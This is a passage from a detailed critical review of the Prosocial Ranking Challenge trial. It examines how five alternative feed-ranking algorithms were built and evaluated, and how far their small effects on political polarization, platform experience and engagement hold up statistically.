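These arms add up to 9,709 people, not 9,386. The larger number counts everyone who kept the extension for a week, including 323 people who had not completed the baseline survey. (Elsewhere the paper gives 9,701 for the same group and doesn't explain the difference of eight.)

The organizers originally planned to start in the summer and finish just after the election. Recruitment and software took longer than expected, so they pushed the schedule back by about two months. They held the midline survey from 29 October to 5 November because they feared the election result would obscure any earlier effect of the feeds. The endline survey ran from 10 to 20 January 2025, just before the presidential inauguration.

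The trial is usually described as lasting six months, roughly the time the extension collected data, from September to February. But by the endline survey, the first two rankers had run for a little over four months and the other three for a little over three. On Facebook, those three had run for less than three months when the survey opened. The team argues that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so the trial probably captured lasting effects. That seems reasonable for the two rankers that started in September, but less certain for the other three, which had run for only about three months.

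### Turning answers into an effect

The team preregistered the trial, meaning that it published its planned measurements before starting, so that it could not later pick whichever ones looked best. Beknazar-Yuzbashev's *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), the registry entry, lists ten primary outcomes:

- mental health
- support for partisan violence
- beliefs about the other party's support for violence
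- affective polarization
- empathy with the other party
- political knowledge, tested with real and altered headlines
- meaningful connections on the platforms
- good and bad experiences on the platforms
- negative emotions
- social media use, including active time, the minutes a day in which a platform is the page in use

The polarization measure combines feeling thermometers for the two parties with questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each. To measure negative emotions, the extension placed a survey question in the feed at most once a week.

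To estimate effects, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose the average thermometer gap moved like this:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 | 43 | +3 |
| New feeds | 41 | 42 | +1 |

The estimated effect is 1 − 3 = −2 points. Looking only at the people with new feeds would suggest that the feeds had made things worse by a point, when the election campaign was pushing everyone apart. Comparing only the final answers would give −1, because it ignores that the treated group started a point higher.

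The full model applies the same idea to three surveys:

answer = person's usual level + shift for everyone in that survey + β × treated + error

Here "treated" is 1 if the person's ranker had already started and 0 otherwise, and β is the effect. A participant in the Add News arm counts as treated at midline, when the ranker had been changing Facebook for about a week, and again at endline, after nearly three months. The estimate therefore averages over short and long exposures. It will understate the eventual effect if effects build up slowly and overstate it if they fade.

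Active time came from daily records. For these records, the model also compares activity on the same calendar day among people who enrolled at the same time, so that a surge on election night isn't mistaken for the effect of a ranker.

The main estimates pool all five rankers and compare them with the control group. Pooling makes it easier to detect the small effects expected. The standard error of an estimate measures its random uncertainty, and a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a true effect 2.8 times that size. For polarization, the standard error was about 0.018 SD for a single ranker and 0.012 SD for the pool, so the trial could reliably detect an effect of about 0.05 SD from one ranker or 0.034 SD from all five together. The target in the call was 0.1 SD with 1,500 people per arm, so the trial was more sensitive than planned, even with fewer people. Much of the added sensitivity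 probably came from comparing people with their own earlier answers.

However, the pooled figure averages the effects of five quite different algorithms, a combination no platform would ever run. It can show whether feeds designed by informed researchers can reduce polarization at all, but not whether all five did so or two worked well and three did nothing.

### Departures from the plan

The team registered the first two rankers on 29 August 2024, before they started. According to the paper, the team submitted an amendment adding the other three before those started on 5 and 6 October. The registry published its latest update on 22 October, which would be consistent with the paper's account if publication took at least 17 days. The original entry took 14 days to publish. The experimental design is hidden in the public entry until the trial ends, so readers can't use it to check that the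 team had planned to pool the arms.

Several changes to the measurements look harmless. The researchers merged the two outcomes on connections and experiences into one four-question measure, the Neely index, because both sets of questions came from the same source. They had also mistakenly registered a question about friends as part of the social trust measure, so they reported the results with and without it. For polarization, they had registered only a plan to standardize the answers and add them up. Taken literally, that would add warmth toward one's own party to warmth toward the other instead of measuring the gap between them. The team used the difference, as other researchers usually do.

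Other changes reduced the information the trial produced. Because of a software fault, the researchers lost records of which Facebook posts people had viewed before September, so they counted total engagements instead of engagements per post seen. They postponed results on toxic and political content to a later paper, including whether the rankers worked differently for people who usually see a lot of it. They had also planned to re-rank 50 items on every page, but this was impossible on Facebook. They dropped several classifiers from the two Jigsaw rankers, including one for nuance that turned out to detect mostly long comments.

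The most important departure from the plan is that the paper reports no correction for multiple comparisons, which means requiring stronger evidence for each result when a study tests many things at once. In April 2024, the organizers wrote in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables* that they would apply this correction to the primary outcomes. If ten independent outcomes each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Some of the trial's outcomes are related, so the exact figure would differ, but a result that only just passes the usual 5% threshold deserves less confidence here than in a study with a single outcome.

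## What did the five tested algorithms do to people's feeds?

Two of the five rankers reordered the posts a platform had sent, without adding or removing any. Two others replaced political posts with different ones. The fifth only added news reports. The descriptions in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* show that the designers also had quite different ideas about what makes a post good for relations between the parties.

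To protect participants' privacy, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge told contest entrants that their final versions could not rely on outside services such as GPT-4. With only half a second to return a feed, the three contest winners did their slow work in advance, on posts they had collected from public accounts, and left only a quick step for the moment someone opened the page. (Two of them did end up using OpenAI's models, but only on the public posts.)

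### Ranking by tone

Uprank Bridging and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic both use Jigsaw's Perspective API, a service that scores a piece of text for qualities such as insult or threat. It is best known for its toxicity score. In 2024 Jigsaw added experimental scores for more attractive qualities, which it called bridging attributes. Uprank Bridging averages six of them:

score = (reasoning + personal story + affinity + compassion + respect + curiosity) / 6

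Reasoning means making specific or well-argued points without disrespect. A personal story has to support what the author says. Affinity means referring to interests or outlooks the author shares with someone else. Compassion means showing concern for other people's feelings, and respect means appreciating another person or acknowledging their validity. Curiosity means trying to understand someone or something better, usually by asking.

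The other ranker starts from the same average and subtracts two penalties:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Persuasion" here means manipulative rhetoric. It averages a fearmongering score, a stereotyping score, and a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation (portraying people as inferior or as outsiders). The team combined the last three because their scores were strongly correlated, and counting them separately would have penalized much the same thing three times. The toxicity term averages scores for toxicity, identity attack, insult and threat.

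Suppose a nurse posts about the night a budget cut closed her ward. She gives figures on what has happened to waiting times, describes a patient she had to send away, and finishes by calling the governor's voters heartless people who will get someone killed. With invented scores between 0 and 1 and the published weights, the calculation looks like this:

| Attributes | Scores for the nurse's post | Weight on each | Contribution |
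|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect, curiosity | 0.6, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | +1/6 | +0.45 |
| Fearmongering, stereotyping | 0.5, 0.7 | −1/6 | −0.20 |
| Scapegoating, moral outrage, alienation | 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 | −1/18 | −0.10 |
| Toxicity, identity attack, insult, threat | 0.4, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 | −1/8 | −0.15 |

Uprank Bridging uses only the top row, so the post scores 0.45. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic uses all four rows, and the post scores 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. Now put it in a feed with two calmer posts:

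| Post | Uprank Bridging | Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's post | 0.45 (first) | 0.00 (last) |
| A reporter's explanation of the city budget | 0.25 (second) | 0.23 (first) |
| A neighbour's garden, with a caption asking what the blue flower is | 0.20 (last) | 0.20 (second) |

It is debatable whether the fall is an improvement. Most of the nurse's post is exactly what Jigsaw designed its attributes to find, and a supporter of the governor might have learned something from it, at least until the last sentence.

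The team describes this ranker as pushing down outrage, but it gives moral outrage only a third of the weight of stereotyping. The nurse's score of 0.9 for outrage lowers her post's total by 0.05, while the same score for stereotyping would have lowered it by 0.15. In practice, an outraged post will often score high on scapegoating and alienation too, so the total penalty is usually larger than the penalty for outrage alone.

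Neither formula includes an engagement term or depends on who is reading, so a post has the same score for everyone. Both rankers ran wherever a platform ranked posts or comments by algorithm. The other three changed only the posts in the main feed.

On average, the two rankers moved each post by about 30% of the length of the slate, or 15 places in a slate of 50. Shuffling 50 posts at random would move each one by about 17 places on average, so the new order had little to do with the platform's original order. Someone who scrolled through the whole slate would have seen the same posts as before, but someone who stopped after ten would have seen a largely different selection. The exception was Facebook, where the first ten posts formed a separate batch, so that person would have seen the same ten in a new order.

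### How far to trust the scores

Jigsaw built the experimental classifiers by further training a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model on human ratings of online comments. The comments came from Reddit, Wikipedia, *The New York Times* and Civil Comments, a public archive of comments posted on news sites between 2015 and 2017.

The team reports how well most of the classifiers did on test data, using a measure called AUC. For the respect classifier, AUC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random comment that human raters labelled respectful than to a random one that they didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The results are good for both the six bridging attributes, which range from 0.86 for affinity to 0.96 for respect, and the negative attributes with a reported figure, which range from 0.88 to 0.97.

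However, the nuance classifier, which the team dropped because it mostly detected long comments, had an AUC of 0.88, better than affinity, curiosity or reasoning. It was supposed to find comments that took in several points of view, and the team blames its failure on poor training data. If raters tended to label long comments as nuanced, a classifier that measured length would pass any test built from the same ratings. A high AUC therefore can't rule out similar shortcuts in the classifiers that remained. (The main text of the paper still lists nuance among the qualities that Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic promoted, which is a mistake.)

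The team removed several other classifiers from that ranker. The severe toxicity classifier was nearly identical to the toxicity one. The classifiers for profanity, sexually explicit language and flirtation flagged too many constructive posts. Another, for appeals to power, was in the plan but was never built.

*Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) describes how some of the training labels were made. A small group of paid raters labelled 11,973 of the Civil Comments for six qualities, four of which (reasoning, curiosity, respect and compassion) are included in Uprank Bridging's average. Raters usually do this kind of work alone, from written instructions, but these raters helped revise the definitions during training and then met every week for ten weeks to discuss hard cases.

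The raters agreed more than usual. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Alpha was 0.63 for curiosity, compared with 0.19 in an earlier dataset labelled in the ordinary way, and 0.44 for reasoning, up from 0.31. Even after weeks of discussion, the raters still differed a good deal about which comments were well reasoned.

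Agreement also doesn't show that the raters were right, as the researchers point out. Of the seven raters who answered a survey about themselves, six called themselves liberal and one preferred not to say. All seven lived in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area, and one found it very difficult to stay unbiased about far-right politics. The researchers had asked the raters to take the author's point of view, which should have helped. They still list the lack of political variety as a limitation, and it is a concern because the classifier was meant to bridge a political divide but learned to recognize respect and alienation partly from people on one side of it.

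The comments also differed from the posts in a 2024 feed. They came from news sites, raters saw each one without the surrounding comments, and the researchers had used another model to select comments likely to show the qualities they wanted. A classifier that does well on such comments can do worse on a joke from X or a post in a Facebook family group. The team doesn't report a test on the posts that participants saw.

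In 2019 a University of Washington study found that Perspective, which produces the toxicity score, was more likely to label tweets in "Black-aligned English" as offensive, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*. Jigsaw says it has since made progress on such biases, and the classifiers have changed substantially. If any of the bias remained in 2024, the Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic algorithm would have moved some Black users' posts down the feed because of their dialect.

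Even with perfect classifiers, the two rankers would reward how people write, regardless of whom they are writing to. A post in which a Democrat thanks fellow canvassers, tells a moving story about one of them and asks how everyone is coping would score very well on compassion, affinity, respect and curiosity, even if it appealed to no Republicans. The raters' definition of respect concerned "views and beliefs different from their author's own", but the definition given for the trial covers appreciation of anybody.

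### Asking a model what both parties would value

Diverse Approval was the only ranker that tried to estimate how people on both sides would receive a post. Its designers reasoned that an author whose political posts appeal to both sides has probably thought about how opponents will react, and that such posts are more likely to describe shared experiences.

Every six hours, the team's software collected new posts from a fixed list of sources that included news outlets with little political slant, civil society organizations, state governors, members of Congress and the sources used by Challenging Stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rated each post from 1 to 5 on whether an average Republican would find it "valuable, interesting, and engaging", and did the same for an average Democrat. To be eligible, a post needed at least a 3 on both ratings. Its bridging score was the lower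 of the two, which is the rule Remesh uses, and posts with higher scores were more likely to go into feeds.

When a participant opened the main feed, a faster classifier identified civic posts, and the ranker replaced each one with a post from this collection. The replacement had to be recent and new to that participant, and no source could supply more than one at a time. If less than 15% of the slate was originally civic, the ranker added more posts at random positions to reach 15%.

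The team originally proposed, in the finalists' pitches published by the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, to replace only civic posts that failed to appeal across the divide, and to use similar posts as substitutes. The ranker in the trial replaced civic posts whether or not they were divisive, and took the substitutes from one pool for all participants. Someone who followed local school politics could lose a civil post about the school board and get a governor's announcement about highways instead.

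How much of a feed changed depended on how political it already was. A person who mainly followed politics would have had far more of their feed replaced than someone who followed cooking. The ranker removed nearly as many posts as it added, which suggests that most participants' feeds were at least 15% civic.

To find civic posts, the team used a version of PoliBERTweet, a language model built for political tweets. They trained it on 31,359 posts from X that people had labelled for Milli and colleagues' audit. On posts held back for testing, it was right 89.3% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.73, a measure that ignores posts correctly classified as not civic. These figures imply that, out of 100 posts, it would correctly flag about 14 as civic and misclassify about 11, either by missing a civic post or by flagging an ordinary one. If it flagged an ordinary post by mistake, the ranker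 would replace that post with a political one. The test used only posts from X, but the ranker also ran on Facebook and Reddit.

The model's ratings are a more serious weakness, because the ranker can measure cross-party approval only if they are accurate, and the team did not systematically validate them. The team could fairly easily have shown a few hundred of the posts to actual Republicans and Democrats and compared their answers with the model's. Without that check, it is hard to know whether GPT-4o-mini gave a fair picture of an average Republican or something closer to a caricature. Posts can also score well on the question the model was asked without improving relations between the parties. For example, both sides might find a report of a corruption scandal valuable, interesting and engaging.

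The team also kept changing the ranker during the trial. On 12 October 2024 it raised the minimum share of civic posts to 20%, and nine days later lowered it back to 15%. On 26 October it added news sources with a wider range of political slants. After the election it cut the maximum age of inserted posts from five days to one, because posts written before the result looked badly out of date. From 14 November it used GPT-4o-mini to screen out state and local politics. A bug also kept the ranker from working until 21 October for anyone who reached X through its old twitter.com address. Any result for Diverse Approval is therefore an average over several versions.

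### Posts that defy expectations

The Challenging Stereotypes team wanted to use examples to correct partisans' mistaken beliefs about each other. Research has found that people tend to think their opponents hold more extreme and more uniform opinions than they do, and that they overestimate how badly their opponents think of them. People also believe their own side will punish them for engaging with the other side, although those who do engage often gain in reputation.

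Many of its examples come from what researchers call surprising validators, credible people from one's own side who support something associated with the other side. If an environmental group says a new gas plant will cut pollution, a reader who distrusts the gas industry may take the claim more seriously than if the industry had made it. The team also looked for members of the other party who contribute thoughtfully to a debate within the reader's own side.

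It gathered posts from 139 Facebook pages and groups, 413 X accounts and 95 Reddit communities, many of them suggested by ChatGPT and Claude. GPT-4o then answered a long list of questions about each post, including whether it was ideologically surprising. In the examples given to guide the model, Texas producing more solar energy than California and a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African Americans counted as surprising, but a Republican calling for lower taxes did not.

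The other questions mainly filtered out poor material. The ranker rejected posts that scored too high for being obscure, frivolous, conspiratorial, pessimistic or likely to provoke outrage. It also limited how partisan a post could be by requiring a GPT-4o rating between 2.1 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale from extremely conservative (1) to extremely liberal (7). This excluded posts rated simply "conservative" (2) or "liberal" (6), so the remaining posts were fairly moderate.

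Each eligible post then had two scores, and the ranker used the higher one. The first was the model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how much the post challenged political stereotypes. The second, the source-post mismatch score, was specific to each participant. The ranker calculated how similar a post's positions were to the participant's own survey answers on nine subjects, such as immigration, abortion and Donald Trump. It averaged this similarity over all posts from the same source to measure how closely the participant usually agreed with that source. It then identified posts whose similarity differed from their source's average.

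A conservative reader might see a post in favour of more immigration, with a similarity of 0.5 to her views, from a magazine whose posts average 0.9. She is likely to trust the source but disagree with the post, so the mismatch is high. A post she agrees with from a source she usually disagrees with would also score well. The ranker favoured posts where the lower of the two similarities was moderate rather than as low as possible, which presumably spared people the posts they would have found most objectionable.

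The team's finalist pitch was based entirely on the mismatch, but the mismatch became secondary in the trial. Its score could not rise above about 0.9, while the stereotype score could reach 1, so the posts that best defied stereotypes always ranked first, and those posts were the same for everyone.

On each visit to the main feed, a small classifier picked out the 20% of posts that were most political, or ten in a slate of 50, and the ranker replaced them with alternating liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning posts. A person with 20 political posts would keep ten of them, but a person with only three would apparently lose those three and seven nonpolitical posts, and end up with a more political feed than before.

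The team set the filters by labelling posts by hand and choosing cut-offs that seemed suitable, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for GPT-4o's ratings or for the small classifier. Many of the highest-scoring posts came from familiar political news sources, including The Hill and Fox News on both Facebook and X. The program that rated new posts stopped working around 12 January 2025 and the team did not fix it until 28 January, so the ranker kept showing posts more than three days old, which it would normally have discarded. The final survey overlapped with this period, so some participants in this arm probably answered it while their feeds contained these old posts.

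A surprising post also won't necessarily please both sides. One example in the prompt was a prominent conservative endorsing a Democrat. A Democrat may read the endorsement as evidence that conservatives are more varied than they seem, while a Republican may just see the endorser as a traitor.

### Adding reliable news

Add News had the more conventional aim of showing people more factual reporting on public affairs, so that they would know more about politics, take more interest in it and hold more accurate beliefs. Improving how people felt about their political opponents was not the main purpose, though an earlier experiment in which people subscribed to news from the other side had reduced polarization slightly.

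The team chose 95 outlets that both NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, two services that rate news organizations, listed as highly reliable. It collected posts from the outlets' own accounts on Facebook and X, and searched Reddit news communities for posts that linked to the outlets. It then drew posts from this collection using weights of 25% for left-leaning outlets, 50% for moderate ones and 25% for right-leaning ones.

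The ranker then matched news to each participant. It randomly selected 50 posts the platform had recently served that person and converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a text is about. Texts on similar subjects have similar embeddings. For each of the 50 posts, the ranker found the five news posts whose embeddings were closest and gave each a point. It then put the 50 news posts with the most points into a queue in random order.

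Suppose 12 of the 50 sampled posts are about hurricanes. A report on hurricane insurance might be among the five closest matches for nine of them and so score 9, while a report on a trade dispute might score 1. The person gets the insurance story, which is more likely to interest them. But the description includes no check that a story is about politics or public affairs, so someone whose feed was full of basketball posts could presumably have received a lot of well-sourced basketball news.

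The matching also weakened the political balance. The team applied the 25–50–25 split to the pool of news but did not try to preserve it when choosing stories for each person, so many people could have received an unbalanced selection. If right-leaning outlets covered someone's favourite subjects more often, that person would have received more stories from them.

Inserted news could make up at most 15% of the posts a person saw in a day, and the ranker removed nothing. The team relied on the two rating services to judge reliability and reports no test of how well the matching worked. The main known fault is that collection of Facebook posts stopped around the week of 29 October, during the pre-election survey. The ranker was built to keep using the last posts collected but not to repeat a story within 48 hours, so it would have run short of fresh news.

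Like Add News, other rankers were unpolished. In announcing the results, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organizers acknowledge that they "didn't really have a user testing cycle." A platform would normally try a new feed on a few people and fix whatever annoyed them before running a large test.

### Which of them reward bridging?

| Ranker | What it rewards | What it did to the feed | Evidence that its scores work | Known faults |
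|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Constructive tone | Reordered posts and comments, moving them by about 30% of the slate | Good results on test comments | Some labels came from a group with no declared conservatives |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Constructive tone without hostility | The same | Good results on test comments | The same, plus possible bias against some dialects |
| Diverse Approval | Predicted approval by both parties | Replaced civic posts and kept them at 15% or more of the feed | Civic classifier 89% accurate; approval ratings not systematically validated | Several rule changes; missed twitter.com until 21 October |
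| Challenging Stereotypes | Ideological surprise | Replaced the 20% of posts that were most political | Cut-offs set by hand; no accuracy figures | Stale posts from 12 to 28 January |
| Add News | Reliable news on familiar subjects | Added up to 15% | Outside ratings of the outlets | Facebook collection stopped around 29 October; no balance for each person |

Only Diverse Approval rewards posts for approval from both parties, which it estimates with a language model rather than from what Republicans and Democrats actually like. The two Perspective rankers reward tone, Challenging Stereotypes rewards surprise, and Add News rewards reliable reporting. Any of the five might still increase understanding and trust between the parties, which is what bridging means.

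Relying on a model was probably unavoidable. The platforms have plenty of data on how members of both parties react to posts, but a browser extension records reactions only from people who install it. With fewer than 10,000 participants spread over three platforms, hardly any post would have had enough recorded reactions from both parties to be scored.

The rankers' names make the results easy to misread. The paper's combined result, "Bridging Pooled", covers the two Perspective rankers but leaves out Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to what Ovadya and Thorburn had proposed.

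## What did the trial find?

People who received one of the new feeds became slightly less polarized than people in the control group. Averaged over all five rankers, the polarization index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 49th percentile. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by 1.5 points; the average gap was about 40 points. People also rated their recent experiences on the platforms slightly lower.

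The table gives the pooled survey results from *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. The last column, calculated from the standard errors, shows the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Effect (SD) | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 | 0.012 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Experiences on the platforms (Neely index) | −0.038 | 0.012 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
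| Social trust | +0.062 | 0.029 | +0.005 to +0.119 |
| Well-being | −0.003 | 0.019 | −0.040 to +0.034 |
| Empathy with the other party | +0.012 | 0.028 | −0.043 to +0.067 |
| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 | 0.018 | −0.015 to +0.055 |
| Belief that the other party supports violence | +0.018 | 0.027 | −0.035 to +0.071 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | 0.046 | −0.114 to +0.066 |

The five results at the bottom are all null, but some are more informative than others. The feeds almost certainly didn't change average well-being by more than about 0.04 SD in either direction. The result for news knowledge is much less certain. Each survey tested it with only five headlines, so the trial could have missed an improvement of 0.06 SD. The in-feed question about negative emotions also showed no detectable effect, but it received only 2,297 answers.

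The 1.5-point change in the thermometer gap is easier to picture than the index, but less certain. Its standard error is 0.79 points, so it is significant only at the 10% level, and the true change could be anything from a 3-point drop to no drop. The other half of the index, how comfortable people are having friends in each party, also improved, but not significantly. Only the combined index is significant at the 5% level. Averaging several questions cancels some of the noise, which is a normal reason to use an index, and the team had registered this one in advance.

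About half of the narrowing came from people feeling warmer toward the other party (0.025 SD) and half from people feeling cooler toward their own (0.028 SD). Neither change is statistically significant by itself, so the trial doesn't establish that the feeds made people like the other party more.

Social trust, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. (On the questionnaire, 0 meant "most people can be trusted" and 100 meant "you can't be too careful", so the team presumably reversed the scale before analysing it.)

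### Did bridging content do the work?

| Ranker | Polarization | Neely index | Social trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044 (0.017) | −0.068 (0.018) | +0.068 (0.042) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (0.017) | −0.016 (0.019) | +0.097 (0.041) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (0.019) | −0.064 (0.017) | +0.041 (0.041) |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (0.019) | −0.025 (0.019) | +0.025 (0.042) |
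| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (0.018) | −0.010 (0.018) | +0.078 (0.043) |

All effects are in standard deviations (SD), with standard errors in brackets. For polarization, only the effects of "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" are statistically significant at the 5% level. The data don't show that these two rankers worked and the other three didn't. The largest difference between rankers, between "Add News" and "Diverse Approval", is 0.033 SD. By a rough calculation, its standard error is about 0.02 SD, so chance could easily produce it, especially as it is the largest of ten possible comparisons. Stray acknowledges in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement that the trial was too small to tell the rankers apart.

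Five equally effective rankers would probably have produced a similar table. If every ranker had a true effect of −0.027 SD, the standard errors of 0.017 to 0.019 would have given each about a one-in-three chance of reaching significance, so one or two of the five would be expected to do so. Their estimates would also overstate the true effect, because an estimate had to be around −0.035 or lower to be significant.

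Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, was most struck that all five estimates were negative, and took this as a sign that the platforms' own algorithms tend to polarize people and that most alternatives would be an improvement. That may be true, but the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. If no ranker had any effect, five independent estimates would all be negative about 3% of the time. These five aren't independent, because they share one control group. If that group became a little more polarized by chance, every ranker would appear to reduce polarization. Allowing for that raises the figure to about 11%.

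The team's abstract concludes that "bridging content can improve some societal outcomes", but the results do not fully support this. The largest estimated effect came from Add News, whose designers mainly wanted to inform people, and the smallest came from Diverse Approval, the only ranker that chose posts for their predicted appeal to both parties. The two rankers based on Jigsaw's classifiers have a combined effect of −0.029 SD with a standard error of 0.015, which is significant only at the 10% level. The four rankers other than Add News average −0.022 SD, which would probably not be significant at the 5% level either.

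The trial is evidence that changing a feed can reduce polarization slightly, but it is much weaker evidence that bridging causes the reduction. It also doesn't show that ranking by diverse approval fails, because that ranker's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.046 to +0.024 SD and the ranker relied on a language model's untested predictions of what each party would value.

The same caution applies to the idea that a feed has to push hostile posts down as well as civil posts up. Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*, an entry in a library of design ideas for platforms, describes the evidence for Uprank Bridging as "a single null result" and suggests that promoting civility alone may not be enough. Stray's team makes a similar suggestion but notes that the two Jigsaw rankers did not differ significantly. The range for Uprank Bridging, −0.052 to +0.022, includes the other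 Jigsaw ranker's estimate of −0.042. Pushing hostile posts down may well help, but the trial can't establish this.

### A slightly worse experience

The fall in the Neely index is small (0.038 SD) but statistically the strongest of the survey results. The abstract describes it as an increase in reports of negative experiences, but the index combines two questions about bad experiences with two about good ones (making a meaningful connection and learning something useful). The team reports only the combined score, so people may have had more bad experiences, fewer good ones, or both.

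Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the fall. The team doesn't know why, but offers some guesses. News is often depressing, and posts that contradict what people believe can be unpleasant to read. The rankers might also have replaced posts from accounts people valued with posts from strangers.

That last explanation doesn't fit the results very well. Add News removed nothing, though its stories pushed other posts down. Diverse Approval replaced every civic post it found, yet its effect on the Neely index was close to zero. The content of the added posts seems a more likely cause, but nobody has yet analysed the posts that people saw.

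The two rankers with the clearest effects on polarization differ in their drawbacks. Add News had the largest fall in the Neely index of all five rankers. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had no significant fall, and it was the only ranker that significantly raised social trust. That would make it a natural first choice for another trial, although it would probably do less well the second time because it would have been chosen for its good results in this one.

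### Did it sacrifice engagement?

The full title of the paper ends with "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement". The main evidence is active time, in minutes a day:

| Platform | Average use | Change | Standard error | Change as a share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5.5 | −0.37 | 0.13 | −7% |
| X | 3.0 | +0.32 | 0.08 | +11% |
| Reddit | 1.8 | −0.20 | 0.07 | −11% |
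| All three | 8.5 | −0.19 | 0.11 | −2% |

The averages are low because they cover only computers and include people who didn't use a given platform at all. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev's registry entry, the primary measure is the total for all three platforms. That total fell by about 2%, which passes only the 10% threshold. The range runs from a loss of nearly 5% to a gain of 0.3%, so the trial did not clearly find a loss, but it did not rule out one that a company would care about. (The separate changes add up to −0.24 minutes, not −0.19, and the separate averages add up to more than 8.5. The team doesn't explain how it calculated the combined figure.)

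No company earns money from the combined engagement figure, since Facebook's owner gains nothing when people spend longer on X. Stafford points out that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, despite the headline.

As well as time spent, the team counted likes, shares and other actions, which fell by 0.24 a day on Facebook, rose by 0.41 on X and hardly changed on Reddit. Combined, they rose by 0.13 a day, or about 2%, which is not significant. This result supports the paper's title better than the result for time spent does. The team reports no effect on advertising views, which affect revenue more directly. An earlier experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did reduce advertising views, and they concluded that platforms face a trade-off between reducing toxicity and increasing engagement.

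There is also a problem with the pooled figures for time, which becomes visible when they are set beside the estimates for each ranker:

| Ranker | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
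| Plain average of the five | −0.29 | +0.13 | −0.12 |
| Plain average of the first two | −0.33 | +0.31 | −0.21 |
| Pooled figure reported by the team | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |

The arms are about the same size, so a pooled estimate should be close to the plain average of all five. The pooled estimate for X is more than twice that average and nearly matches the average of the two Jigsaw rankers.

This is probably because the statistical model compares people on a given day only with others who had the same enrollment and start dates. Participants in the control group had no real start date, so the team assigned them one, which for most would have been 6 September, when the two Jigsaw rankers started. The other three rankers started in October, so most people in those arms would have had nobody in the control group to be compared with and would have contributed almost nothing to the pooled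 result. The separate estimates avoid this problem because the team reset the control group's start date for each one, and the polarization result avoids it because it comes from a simpler model.

If this is right, the headline figures for active time describe only two of the five rankers. The gain on X would still be real for some feeds, but smaller on average. Diverse Approval is a clear exception, as average time on X fell by 17%.

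Stray writes in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement that the team doesn't know why X differs from the other platforms. Stafford speculates that X had pushed so far toward infuriating content that participants found a calmer feed a respite and used it more. Alternatively, some people may have switched from Facebook to X. Among participants who had not used X in the two weeks before their feeds could change, time on Facebook hardly fell (−0.02 minutes, with a standard error of 0.09). This is consistent with switching, but people who never use X may respond differently for other reasons.

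Stray and his co-authors conclude, more modestly, that nobody can assume every platform already has the best possible combination of profit and social benefit. The increase on X supports this. "Without sacrificing engagement" is a fair description of the results for most of the rankers on X, but not of the results on Facebook.

### How firm is the polarization result?

The most serious weakness is the missing correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes. With nine primary outcomes (the team merged two of the original ten into one), a result would need a p-value below about 0.006. The p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect. It is about 0.02 for polarization and about 0.002 for the Neely index. Polarization also fails a less strict correction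 that limits the expected share of false positives. After correction, the only significant change in a primary outcome is that people's experiences got worse.

The polarization result still has value, because polarization was a central target of the trial and a reader who cared only about that outcome could reasonably ignore the others. But if the true effect is exactly what the team estimated, an identical second trial would have only about a 60% chance of finding it statistically significant.

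Dropout was heavy but nearly equal across the arms, which makes it a less serious problem. The team also repeated the analysis with people who kept the extension for at least two days and with those who kept it for at least two weeks, and found effects of −0.027 and −0.025 SD, respectively. These checks can't show how the feeds affected people who never answered again, who may have been less interested in politics or more easily annoyed.

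Dropout matters more for the claim that the effect lasts. Stray calls the results "sustainable" and describes the effects of an algorithmic change as permanent and possibly compounding. But the team's estimate combines the pre-election and January surveys, and more people answered the earlier one. The team doesn't report separate results for each survey, which would be fairly easy to add and very useful.

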